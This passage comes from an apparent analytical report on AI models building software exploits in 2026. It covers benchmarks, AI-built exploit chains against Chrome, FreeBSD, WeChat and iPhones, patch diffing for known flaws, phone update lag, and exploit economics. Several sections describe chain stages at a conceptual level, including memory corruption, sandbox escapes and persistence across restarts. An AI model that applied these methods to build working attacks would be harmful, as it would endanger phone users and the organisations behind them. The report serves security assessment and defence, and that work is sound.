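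Because models' training data may include information about old flaws, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra achieved code execution 39% of the time. Sol did so 5.5% of the time, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limit on turns. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Astra scored 100% on the older flaws but only 39% on the new ones. Stricter scoring can't explain the drop, since a perfect score on the older flaws already required code execution. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution at all. Memory may also have helped with the older ones. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques and did not see them copy published exploits, but they don't claim to have ruled copying out. The 39% score is the better guide to what a model could do with a newly reported flaw. Astra still did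 several times better than Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for this work.

### How far these tests are from a phone

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a flaw, and each task covers one stage of an attack. Neither includes a phone, and their V8 and kernel tests run on PC-type processors, which lack the pointer authentication and memory tagging found in recent iPhones. *Aftershock* came closer to a real attack by using Android kernels and physical Pixels, but it also supplied the flaws and started from an app already on the phone.

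Some tests leave the model to find its own flaw. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model 226 objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra achieved 86 of them and Sol 34, but neither achieved any in the hardest group. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This is a real flaw, but it is a permissions mistake that involves no memory corruption, and the attacker must already have an app on the device. Astra also exploited a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, with the browser's sandbox switched off. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

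An attacker who has many flaws needs only one that works at each stage, so low success rates on single flaws can give a false sense of safety. If a model can exploit a share *p* of the flaws of some type, the chance that at least one of *k* flaws works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With defences on, the best results in ExploitGym were exploits for 17 of 185 V8 flaws and 8 of 193 kernel flaws. At those rates, an attacker would need eight flaws for a better-than-even chance of at least one working V8 exploit, and 17 for a kernel exploit. The formula assumes that the attacker's flaws resemble those in the benchmark, and flaws that are still unfixed in an up-to-date phone are much harder to get. Old flaws are easier to get, and Mythos Preview has built exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

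To chain a working V8 exploit with a working kernel exploit, an attacker also has to escape the browser's process sandbox, which neither benchmark tests, and get the kernel exploit to run from wherever the previous stage ends. Lee and Brumley also leave out the later work of turning an exploit into something that does useful work for an attacker and making it reliable when the target's exact version is uncertain. On the Pixel 9, specialists who already had both exploits had to rewrite one of them before the two would run together.

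## Complete chains that AI has built or helped to build

During 2026, several companies used AI to find flaws in widely used software and chain them into complete attacks. AI sometimes did this with little human help when the targets were servers and desktop browsers. The phone attacks made public so far either did not reach the kernel or came from a team of experienced specialists.

### Servers and browsers

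The clearest case of a model working alone is the exploit that Mythos Preview built for the FreeBSD operating system in April 2026. According to Anthropic, it gives an attacker full control of a server over the network, without an account or password. However, the exploit had only one boundary to cross, because FreeBSD runs the faulty file-sharing code inside its kernel, with no sandbox to escape. Phone exploits usually have to escape a sandbox first.

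To reach the faulty code in FreeBSD, the model needed values specific to each server. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, it didn't have to guess them, because it noticed that the server gives anyone who asks enough information to work them out. It then chained together 20 fragments of existing code. The chain was too long for one request, so the model split it across six.

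Anthropic also had engineers with no formal security training ask Mythos Preview to look for remote attacks overnight. By morning, it had produced a complete, working exploit. These were still engineers at an AI company, so their success is weak evidence of what someone with no technical background could do.

In another case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. An attacker has to get through similar barriers to reach a phone's kernel from a web page.

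On 27 October 2026, Anthropic described five more attacks, all built by an unnamed, unreleased research model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists what each does and requires. The Linux attack lets an outsider run commands on a server with full privileges and without logging in, provided the server accepts multipath TCP connections, which can use several network routes at once. The Windows attack only crashes a server, though an attacker could keep it down by repeating the attack. The Hacker News gives a single identifier for each of these two attacks, so each may have needed only one flaw, like the FreeBSD exploit.

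The Chrome attack is a complete chain of four flaws. A malicious page uses the first to corrupt memory in V8. The second lets the attacker escape V8's own sandbox and take control of the renderer. The attacker is still inside the process sandbox and doesn't know the memory layout of the more privileged browser process outside it. The third flaw, a race condition in CacheStorage, which keeps web content for later use, leaks that layout. The fourth, a use-after-free in Chrome's sign-in feature, lets the attacker run code outside the process sandbox.

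On a standard Mac, the Calculator app opened within seconds of the page loading, with no further clicks. The chain ended there, without attacking the kernel. Attackers often don't need the kernel on a computer, where an ordinary program can usually open many of the user's documents, but phones confine ordinary apps much more tightly.

Anthropic had found many more flaws in Chrome than the four in this chain. Of those it reported to Google, 62 received public identifiers. All 62 were rated high or critical, 13 were sandbox escapes, and Google had fixed them all by 20 October. Having that many flaws helps anyone building a chain, because if one stops working, another can replace it.

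In August 2026, the security company XBOW built a Chrome chain for Windows using agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. One version of the chain relied on a flaw that turned out to be one Google already knew about. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW had built the exploit from interchangeable parts and swapped in a spare flaw.

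The finished chain used three flaws and only required the victim to load a page. The first flaw gave the attacker control of memory inside V8. The second, in the code that reads animated images, let the attacker escape V8's sandbox and make one precise write to the computer's memory. The third, in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the process sandbox, let the attacker use that write to run code on the computer. Like Anthropic's chain, this one escaped the browser's sandbox.

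One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built it with the agents between 2 and 7 August, spending about $40,000 on AI. He estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months, compared with about a fifth of a month for him. But the comparison leaves out a lot of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. Some of the improvement since then probably came from what the team learned and built.

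Google confirmed all three flaws, fixed them and paid XBOW its top reward for a full Chrome exploit. XBOW's chain is better verified than most of the others because Google, as Chrome's maker, had good reason to check that it worked.

### Valuable data without the kernel

Two of the attacks in Anthropic's October report took private data from phones without taking control of them. The first was against Safari. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what another site shows the user. Anthropic's model broke that separation, so a malicious page could, after a single visit, read data from any other site the victim was signed in to, such as an email account or a bank. Apple fixed the problem on iPhones and iPads in June 2026.

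On an iPhone, this attack would not by itself give an attacker access to the camera, the microphone or the contents of other apps. But someone who can read a victim's email can often reset the passwords of their other accounts. The browser already had access to the data the attacker wanted, so the attacker didn't need to go further, as in the attack on Samsung's image library.

The second attack copied photos and other data from a locked Pixel 9 through its USB port. The attacker needed to have the phone in hand, so the attack could work for a thief or an official who has seized a phone, but not against thousands of strangers. Anthropic says Google has fixed the flaw, although The Hacker News found no public record of the fix.

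Calif's attack on WeChat could have spread much more widely. WeChat is China's main messaging app, and people also use it for many other daily tasks. *WeWorm* (Calif, 2026) demonstrates a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. The attacker calls the victim on WeChat and takes over the account while the phone is still ringing. The worm then uses that account to call the victim's friends. The attack is zero-click, and it also works if the victim answers, though they hear nothing. Declining the call stops that attempt, but the attacker can try again while the victim is asleep.

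Calif showed this with three phones. A Pixel 10a called an iPhone 17e and took over its WeChat account, and the iPhone then did the same to another Pixel 10a. In each case the attacker could read and send messages, make calls and act as the account's owner. The attacker has to be on the victim's friend list, which protects people from strangers but does little against a worm, because every victim's account is already on their friends' lists.

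The flaw was a memory bug in WeChat's calling software. Calif's AI found it some time in July 2026, and Calif's engineers learned of it on 23 July. Calif says that finding the flaw and writing the first exploit took about two days, and the worm another week. Its published timeline is longer, with the Android exploit finished on 30 July, the iPhone exploit on 2 August and the polished worm on 11 August, 19 days after the engineers learned of the flaw. Calif's WeChat accounts were banned for several days at the end of July, which explains part of the difference.

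Calif needed only three more days to attack the iPhone after finishing its Android attack, but Project Zero had to replace half of its Pixel 9 chain to attack the next Pixel. Attackers can avoid much of that work by exploiting a flaw in an app that runs on both systems, at least until they need to break out of the app.

WeWorm did not leave the app's sandbox. Calif says an attacker could gain full control of the phone by adding other iOS and Android flaws that Calif has reported, but the demonstration stopped at the WeChat account. The phones' sandboxes may well have worked as intended, but the victims would still have lost their messages and their identity on the app. TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* reports that Tencent, which owns WeChat, confirmed and fixed the flaw and has no reason to believe it affected any users. TNW had not tested the exploit, and Calif has withheld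 the technical details.

Taking over the kernel still gives an attacker much more than access to a single account. One account is of little use to a spy who wants someone's location, calls and messages from every app, but it may be all a thief needs. Stopping before the kernel also makes the attack easier to build, because fewer stages have to work.

### Apple's newest hardware

Calif's exploit against a Mac with MIE, Apple's combination of memory tagging and separation by type, reached the kernel but covered only the last stage of a chain. It starts from an ordinary user account on a Mac with an M5 chip and ends with root access. It uses two flaws and only normal requests to the system, and it avoids pointer authentication because it is a data-only attack.

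Bruce Dang, a researcher at Calif, found the flaws on 25 April 2026, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. An attacker on an iPhone would start in a worse position, because an app's sandbox allows fewer requests than an ordinary Mac account does. Even so, the exploit is the strongest public evidence from that spring that MIE could be beaten, and it came less than eight months after Apple shipped the first phones with MIE.

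In another Calif project, *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*, a researcher used Claude to take apart the first stage of Coruna, the leaked iPhone kit. That stage exploits a race condition in Safari's JavaScript engine to read and write memory. Its timing suited iPhones, and it failed almost every time on a Mac until Claude adjusted it to work reliably.

The researcher spent 40 to 80 hours on this, mostly asking Claude questions to learn how the exploit worked, so the time is a poor measure of how fast Claude could have worked alone. The researcher warns that Claude can give confident but wrong explanations that a learner won't catch. The work stopped at reading and writing memory inside Safari, the first of the steps Coruna has to complete.

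In a separate experiment, Claude wrote an exploit for the same Safari flaw without using Coruna as a reference, and it used a different method. This is some evidence against the idea that models need leaked spyware code to attack iPhones. But the flaw had been public since 2024, so Claude may have learned about it in training, and people have published more about the first stage than about any other.

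On 16 October 2026, at the Hexacon security conference in Paris, Calif demonstrated attacks on the iPhone through Signal and iMessage that came much closer to a full phone chain. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) collects the videos. According to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, the victim only had to open a PDF sent through one of these apps. Soon afterwards, the app icons began to move around the screen. The attack also worked on the folding iPhone Duo, which went on sale that month.

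WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that the attack gave root access to an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, the current version for most iPhones at the time. A recording showed a command-line session with root privileges. Calif hasn't published the flaws, but WinFuture explains that such a chain has to escape the sandbox, take over the kernel and defeat hardware protections such as pointer authentication. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* adds that the attack bypassed MIE.

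The attack also survived a full restart without the help of a computer, which nobody had shown on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. A restart normally removes an attacker who has changed only what is in memory, so an attack that survives one must get past the checks the phone makes each time it starts. Many spyware customers would pay extra for that, since otherwise they have to infect the phone again after every restart.

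Calif says AI and human expertise both helped to find the flaws and reverse-engineer Apple's software. The models included some of Anthropic's, but Calif hasn't said which models it used for which steps or how long the work took. It has no plans to release a tool, and said that iOS 27.2, which was about to come out, would fix most of the flaws.

*Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes a video, published on 3 November, in which Calif attacked an iPhone 18 Pro running a version of iOS older than 27.2. The phone was in Lockdown Mode, which Apple offers to people at risk of targeted spyware. The victim accepted a PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and an animation appeared to show that the attack had worked. The researchers then installed iOS 27.2, and the animation came back as soon as they entered the passcode.

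The video shows that an attacker who is already on the phone can stay there through the update, but not whether the attack works on a phone that already runs iOS 27.2 when the attack begins. Stefan Esser, a member of the team, told the German news site Heise that the attack persists because of a flaw in a place the update doesn't change. Apple hadn't fixed that flaw because Calif had not yet sent it the details.

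Esser also explained that the attack began in the Preview app, which the phone uses to open such files in Lockdown Mode. Preview has MIE's protection only when Lockdown Mode is on, and the team got around that protection. An attacker who sends a PDF to someone with normal settings would therefore face one fewer defence at this stage.

Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, calls the video the first confirmation that Lockdown Mode can be bypassed. Apple said in March that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a phone in Lockdown Mode. The video doesn't contradict this, because it shows a demonstration by researchers. Esser dismisses statements like Apple's as mostly marketing, and says the chain shown at Hexacon had worked in Lockdown Mode too.

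Esser himself says Lockdown Mode can still turn a zero-click attack into one that needs a click, and the victim in the video did have to accept a file. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts. A user can open AirDrop to everyone nearby, but the setting reverts after ten minutes. An attacker using AirDrop would need to be nearby and either be one of the victim's contacts or make the attempt while AirDrop is open to everyone.

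### Who did the work

The cases divide the work between people and models in very different ways.

| Attack | What the AI did | What people did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD server, Mythos Preview | Found the flaw and built the exploit | Wrote the opening request | Several hours |
| Chrome on a Mac, unreleased Anthropic model | Found four flaws and combined them | Initial prompting, with further steps not itemised | Not published |
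| Chrome on Windows, XBOW | Searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit | Chose targets, gave context, challenged results and decided which parts to join | Six days, after months of preparation |
| M5 Mac, Calif | Helped to find both flaws and to build the exploit | Built tools and worked out how to get past MIE | Six days |
| WeChat, Calif | Found the flaw and did most of the work | Decided what to target and how to test it safely | 19 days from learning of the flaw to the finished worm |
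| iPhone 18 Pro, Calif | Helped to find flaws and analyse Apple's software | Contributed expertise, not itemised | Not published |

In XBOW's and Calif's accounts, people mostly chose where to look and judged the results, as Hacktron's specialist did for Opus 4.6 in April. Models have needed less help since then. About three months later, Pedhapati ran a similar test with newer models, described in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built a complete exploit for the renderer of a recent version of Chrome with only limited guidance. A renderer exploit is just the first part of a browser chain, but Opus 4.6 had needed far more guidance against a much older Chrome.

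Human expertise seems to matter most when a defence is new. Calif found that Mythos Preview identified the two M5 flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, and that once the model has learned to attack one kind of problem, it can handle almost any problem of that kind. MIE was unfamiliar, so the people on the team had to contribute more. If that pattern holds, a new defence protects most before anyone has published a way around it.

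*Calif MIE, Part I* describes an attempt to do the same work with almost no expert direction. The security researcher Matt Suiche had an agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, work on Calif's M5 flaw for five days. He left the technical decisions to the agent and acted more like a reviewer, telling it at one point that "grinding won't help, think harder". The agent worked towards root access on a virtual Mac with the usual defences switched on. It had an advantage over Calif's team because it started with the information that someone had already exploited the flaw.

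Comments like Suiche's contain no technical advice, but knowing when an agent is stuck takes judgement. Much of what Hacktron's specialist contributed was also this kind of judgement.

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, about an attack on Chrome, reports that the AI needed experienced people to direct it and check its work, and that they needed the AI to do work that would have taken them far longer. Sometimes the AI also made a connection outside their expertise, in one case by supplying a lemma, a small mathematical result.

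Anthropic's October report makes the strongest claim about autonomy, and the hardest to check. The company says its model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but doesn't say what people did at each step. An initial prompt could be a single sentence or a detailed brief naming the components to attack. Someone also chose the five targets and may have picked the best results from many runs. In XBOW's project, people contributed mostly by choosing the targets and the parts to combine.

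Outside records are better evidence that the flaws are real than that the AI worked autonomously. Apple and Google both credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. Google's notes name "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude", which sounds more like a researcher using a tool than a model working alone. But credit lines don't reliably show who did what, and this one may just follow Google's usual practice of naming a person. Anthropic's claim is plausible because an older model, Mythos Preview, had already combined four browser flaws.

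None of these companies has said how often similar projects failed. Anthropic sells the models, while XBOW and Calif sell security work that relies on them, so all three have a reason to publicise their successes. The cases are good evidence that AI-assisted chains are possible and can be built quickly, but they don't show how likely another attempt is to succeed.

### What nobody has shown yet

As of early December 2026, no agent was publicly known to have taken one instruction and built a chain from a remote starting point to the kernel of an up-to-date phone. Calif's iPhone chain appears to go all the way from a remote start to the kernel, but specialists built it with AI's help. Anthropic's Chrome chain apparently needed little human help, but it ran on a Mac, and it escaped the browser's sandbox but went no further.

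Other reports describe parts of a phone attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in real products, including mobile devices, while attempting benchmark tasks. Carlini and colleagues reported firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, but did not describe a way to reach those flaws remotely.

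The claim that comes closest is secondhand. Rechsteiner reports that Calif said in a talk that it has access to an unreleased "Cyber" model in OpenAI's Astra series, which can supposedly produce attacks needing one click or none within a few hours. Calif has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how much its own experts contribute or how far into the phone such attacks get. The claim isn't far-fetched, given how quickly the same team produced the M5 and WeChat exploits.

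On Android, the remaining gap looks fairly small. A chain like Anthropic's, rebuilt for Android, would give the attacker roughly the powers of an ordinary app, and the kernel exploits in *Aftershock* start from that level of access. An agent would still have to adapt the browser exploits to a phone's processor, find a kernel flaw that the phone's maker hasn't fixed, and make the browser and kernel exploits work together.

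The iPhone has more barriers. Calif has shown that a skilled team with AI can get past them, but not that the AI could have done so without the team.

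## Known flaws on phones that have not been updated

The 2026 chains against up-to-date browsers and phones depended on flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. Many phones have not been updated, and an attacker willing to target those can use flaws that someone else has already found, reported and fixed.

### Why a fix helps an attacker

Anyone who has the versions of a program from before and after an update can compare them to see what changed, a technique called patch diffing. For example, the Pixel 10's video driver did not check how much memory a program asked for. A fix has to add that check, which shows where the flaw was and what kind it was. An attacker then no longer has to search for the flaw, but still has to build the exploit.

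That work used to give people time to install updates. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks. The security firm Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

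Sometimes a fix becomes public before anyone can install it. Firefox's developers put corrected code in a public repository and ship it in a later release. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between these two steps was 19 days.

### Anthropic's test with 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far an AI model could get starting from a patch. They started with 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model worked on an isolated machine with a command line and a text editor but no internet. It received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for each fix, which could have shown the model how to trigger the flaw.

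The model first had to write a program that crashed the old engine but not the new one. It then had to turn that crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript cannot reach. It had three attempts at each task for each flaw.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and the slowest in roughly 12 hours, including the time to trigger the flaw. These times are for the fastest attempt on each flaw, measured from the start of that attempt, so an attacker would have to run dozens of copies of the model at once to match them. If Mythos Preview had started when Mozilla published the fix for the first flaw it exploited, it would have finished the exploit about 18 days before users could install the fix.

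The second part of the study covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft keeps the source code private, so the models worked from compiled programs. They received the old and new versions of these programs, an approximate reconstruction of the old version's source code, a comparison of the changed functions, and Microsoft's short public description of each flaw. A model started as a user with few rights on a virtual machine and had to gain full control of the system.

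Mythos Preview triggered 18 of these flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It gained full control with eight, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic calls these eight exploits "full exploit chains", but each is built on one assigned flaw and only escalates privileges.

| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered a Firefox flaw (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Built a Firefox exploit | 8 | 2 |
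| Triggered a Windows flaw (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Gained full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was the best of the publicly available models. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each, and no public model gained full control of Windows. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 managed to read and write kernel memory and find the kernel's randomized address, but it failed to combine these into an exploit. Anthropic had switched off the public models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would probably have had less success with them. But several models released since then have scored higher than Mythos Preview on exploit benchmarks, so the June results for public models are probably out of date.

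The results don't quite support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that one person with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The eight Windows exploits cost more than $15,000 in total, and the slowest Firefox exploit took half a day. The researchers had also prepared the test machines, the comparisons of old and new code, and an automatic checker, all of which someone without their background would have to get working first. But even if the real cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the weeks of expert labour that such exploits used to take.

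The study also casts doubt on the ratings that help organisations decide which updates to install first. Microsoft had judged that attackers were unlikely or less likely to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control with one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

### What carries over to phones

The Firefox and Windows flaws correspond to the first and last stages of a typical phone chain that starts from a web page. The Windows result is the more useful guide to iPhones because much of iOS is also closed source, so an attacker has to compare compiled code. For Android, *Aftershock* is more direct evidence because its agents exploited known flaws in Android's kernel.

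The study did not test the stages in between. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox tests, the models attacked the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox. The Windows test started from an ordinary user account instead of a sandboxed app. Neither test involved Apple's pointer authentication or memory tagging.

A patch also doesn't show whether a flaw can be exploited on a particular device. Apple's devices contain the Dolby decoder too, but Google Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. Apple's copy was built with an extra check that stops the decoder from writing past the end of its memory.

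### How long Pixel phones waited for fixes

Phone users can wait far longer for a fix than Firefox users. The table shows how long Google took to fix the three flaws in the Pixel chains.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed on Pixel phones | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder | 26 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave driver (Pixel 9) | 20 June 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 200 |
| Video driver (Pixel 10) | 24 November 2025 | February 2026 | 71 |

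Google Project Zero published the BigWave flaw on 19 September 2025 and the Dolby flaw on 15 October. Both were public for 82 days while even a fully updated Pixel 9 still had them. The Dolby exploit had taken a specialist eight person-weeks, or 56 days, so a skilled attacker working from the published details could have built one within those 82 days without AI.

The Dolby fix also reached some products long before others. Google's ChromeOS received it on 18 September 2025, but Dolby did not send it to the Pixel team until 8 October. Samsung was the first phone maker to ship it, on 12 November, and Pixel phones got it 54 days later. In between, anyone could have reverse-engineered Samsung's update to study a flaw that Pixel phones still had.

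Google Project Zero thinks Dolby's description of the flaw contributed to the delay. Dolby told phone makers that the risk increased if an attacker combined the flaw with others, although the flaw alone was enough to take over the decoder. Samsung rated it Critical, while Android rated it Moderate.

Android handled the Pixel 10's driver flaw better. It rated the flaw High from the start, and Jenkins writes that this was the first Android driver flaw he had reported to be fixed within 90 days. The fix still took 71 days, while Mythos Preview needed only 12 hours for its slowest Firefox exploit. This difference matters only once attackers know about a flaw, so quick fixes help most if the details stay private until the fix is ready.

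### How quickly people install updates

Once a maker releases a fix, people still have to install it. Apple publishes the share of iPhones running each major version of iOS, based on phones that use its App Store. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) reports that 66% of them had iOS 26 on 12 February 2026, 150 days after its release. By 7 June, 79% did, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026) reports that even among iPhones introduced in the previous four years, 11% still had iOS 18 and 3% had something older.

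More recent figures come from TelemetryDeck, which provides usage statistics to app developers. Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*, reports that 60.7% of iPhones had iOS 27 by 3 December 2026, up 24.3 percentage points in about a month. Another 32.3% had iOS 26, 5.4% had iOS 18, and 1.7% had an older version.

None of these figures show how many iPhones lack a particular fix. Apple also issues security updates for older versions, and on 26 October 2026 it released iOS 27.2, iOS 26.7.2 and iOS 18.7.11 together. A phone on iOS 26.7.2 may have important fixes that a phone still on the first release of iOS 27 lacks.

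Still, a small share of outdated phones can be enough for an attacker who uses a website. If 10,000 iPhone owners visit a page and their phones match TelemetryDeck's figures, about 700 of them have iOS 18 or older. An attacker who targets one person's phone has much worse odds with known flaws, because that person may well have updated.

Android updates are more fragmented. According to Google Project Zero, an update can depend on a mobile carrier's approval, and some phone makers ship security fixes late or never. Google can avoid that delay for some system libraries by updating them through its Play Store. It could not do this for the Dolby decoder, which is not part of Android itself and reaches phones through their makers. Chrome also updates through the Play Store, so an old phone can run a current browser on an outdated system.

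### Websites that attacked outdated phones

In mid-October 2026, the French security company Sekoia found malicious code on the website of a Ukrainian gas producer. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source*, published on 4 November, describes the campaign behind it. The attackers used websites their targets were likely to visit, and an outdated phone only had to load a page for the attack to begin.

The attackers reached visitors in three ways. They added code to real websites, including those of a US chemical industry association and a Bulgarian military-related organisation. They set up lookalike addresses that displayed the real pages of a luxury London hotel and of America250, which marks 250 years of US independence, while running their code in the background. The widest-reaching method was to tamper with a script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that measures website traffic, from 27 August to 3 September.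 *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that this may have exposed visitors on hundreds of sites, including some belonging to the Ukrainian military and drone makers.

The code identified each visitor's phone and software, then fetched one of three sets of exploits.

| Target | Known flaws used | What the attackers took |
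|---|---|---|
| iOS 16.7 | 2 | Cookies |
| iOS 18.5 | 5, from the DarkSword kit | Messages, passwords, contacts, photos, location history and more |
| Chrome 139 to 145 on Android, except 143 | 2 | Chrome data and saved Wi-Fi passwords |

Cookies are small files that keep a person signed in to a website, so someone who steals them may be able to get into the account without a password. The malware copied data from the phone and did not stay on it. Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers got into.

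It is also unclear whom the attackers were targeting. Sekoia thinks they may have collected data from every vulnerable phone and sorted it later. Markovic (2026) notes in *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* that one compromised site belonged to an Australian medical clinic with no obvious strategic value. Sekoia suspects, with low confidence, that the attackers used sites like this to reach particular people.

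Sekoia attributes the campaign with "moderate to high confidence" to APT29 or at least one of its subgroups. APT29 is an espionage group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Sekoia bases the attribution on similarities to the group's earlier techniques, victims and infrastructure. *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sekoia's analysis also supports the idea that APT29 got the exploits from a third party.

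The published accounts give no evidence that the attackers used AI. They would have had little need for it, at least on iOS 18.5, because DarkSword was a finished kit that several other groups had already used. Lecigne's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes earlier attacks, between November 2023 and July 2024, that used Mongolian government websites and flaws already fixed in iOS and Chrome. Google also linked those attacks to APT29, with moderate confidence. The group seems to have found known flaws useful well before AI could turn patches into exploits cheaply. Attackers could use AI to write exploits for the many fixed flaws that no kit covers.

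### Why every link has to be unpatched

A chain of n-days works only on a phone that still has every flaw in the chain. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (anoni.net community, 2026) lists when the makers fixed the flaws described in Sekoia's report. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in the desktop browser in March 2026. The second flaw in the Android chain was in Qualcomm's graphics driver, and its fix appeared in Android's security bulletin for August 2025. By the time the attackers tampered with Plerdy's script, a vulnerable phone had missed about five months of Chrome updates and a year of system updates.

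A phone with a current Chrome is safe from this chain even if its driver is years out of date, because the attacker's code never runs. If Chrome is old and the driver is current, the attacker can take over the process that displays web pages but can't use the driver flaw to go further.

Suppose 10% of phones lack the Chrome fix and 40% lack the driver fix. The chain needs both flaws, so it can work on at most 10% of phones. If missing one fix were unrelated to missing the other, the figure would be 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The true figure would probably be between 4% and 10%, because people who neglect one kind of update tend to neglect the other.

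On iPhones, fixes for Safari and the kernel usually arrive in the same iOS update. A phone that lacks one fix therefore usually lacks all the later ones, and a chain stops working at the first iOS version that fixes any of its flaws. The attacker can keep the chain working by replacing the exploit for that flaw, as DarkSword's developers did.

The iOS 16.7 exploits used one flaw to run code and another to get past pointer authentication, according to IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026). Apple fixed the second flaw in iOS 16.7.8 in May 2024. The anoni.net community checked three later security notices for iOS 16.7 and did not find the first flaw in any of them, so it could not confirm Sekoia's statement that Apple had fixed both flaws before the campaign began.

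If the first flaw is still open, the fix for the second should protect only phones that have pointer authentication. The iPhone 8 and iPhone X cannot run anything later than iOS 16, and their chips predate pointer authentication. An attacker might need only one flaw on those phones, and their owners could protect themselves only by buying a newer phone or no longer browsing on the old one.

Fixing one flaw in a chain can protect a phone that still has another serious flaw. The Pixel 10's January 2026 update fixed the Dolby decoder but not the video driver, which Google fixed in February. The January update stopped Google Project Zero's chain because the attacker could no longer get into the decoder. The driver flaw remained useful to anyone with another way into the same sandbox.

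N-day exploits make it easier to replace a broken link in a chain, but only if the phone still has the flaw that the replacement uses. If a phone has fixes for some links and not others, an attacker can combine old flaws with new ones. For example, if the phone has a current version of Chrome but an outdated graphics driver, the attacker has to find one new flaw instead of two.

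## What this changes for attackers and defenders

iPhone chains have been too expensive for most attackers. AI can lower the cost, but it also helps the people who look for the same flaws in order to fix them. How much an attacker gains depends partly on what the attacker lacked before.

### What scarcity was worth

Brokers and spyware companies mostly trade in private, so the rewards that phone makers offer are the easiest prices to check. Apple's top reward for a zero-click chain is $1.65 million higher if the chain reaches the kernel.

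Part of such a price covers labour, and part reflects how few people can do the work. Chrome gives a rough idea of the split. Google's top reward for a full Chrome chain is $250,000, and XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI to build one that earned it. XBOW also had to pay its researcher and cover months of preparation, so its profit was smaller than the difference. But a gap that wide attracts more sellers, which normally brings prices down.

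Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki think Apple may reduce its rewards if too many reports qualify. They point out that Apple recently cut a Mac reward from $50,000 to $5,000. It was for fully bypassing the system that controls apps' access to private data. Such a bypass achieves much less than a phone chain, so the cut is weak evidence that iPhone chains have become cheaper. Lower rewards would give researchers less reason to report flaws, and some might sell to a broker instead.

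The price of a chain also affects who gets attacked. If a chain costs $2 million and the buyer can use it on 100 people before someone discovers it, each victim costs $20,000. A government might pay that for a dissident's messages, but a thief would not pay it for an ordinary bank account. If a chain costs $50,000 and a website uses it on 10,000 phones, each victim costs $5. Most of that drop comes from the larger number of victims. Mass use makes discovery more likely, but an attacker who can cheaply replace a chain has less reason to worry about it, as Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki also point out.

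### Who gains

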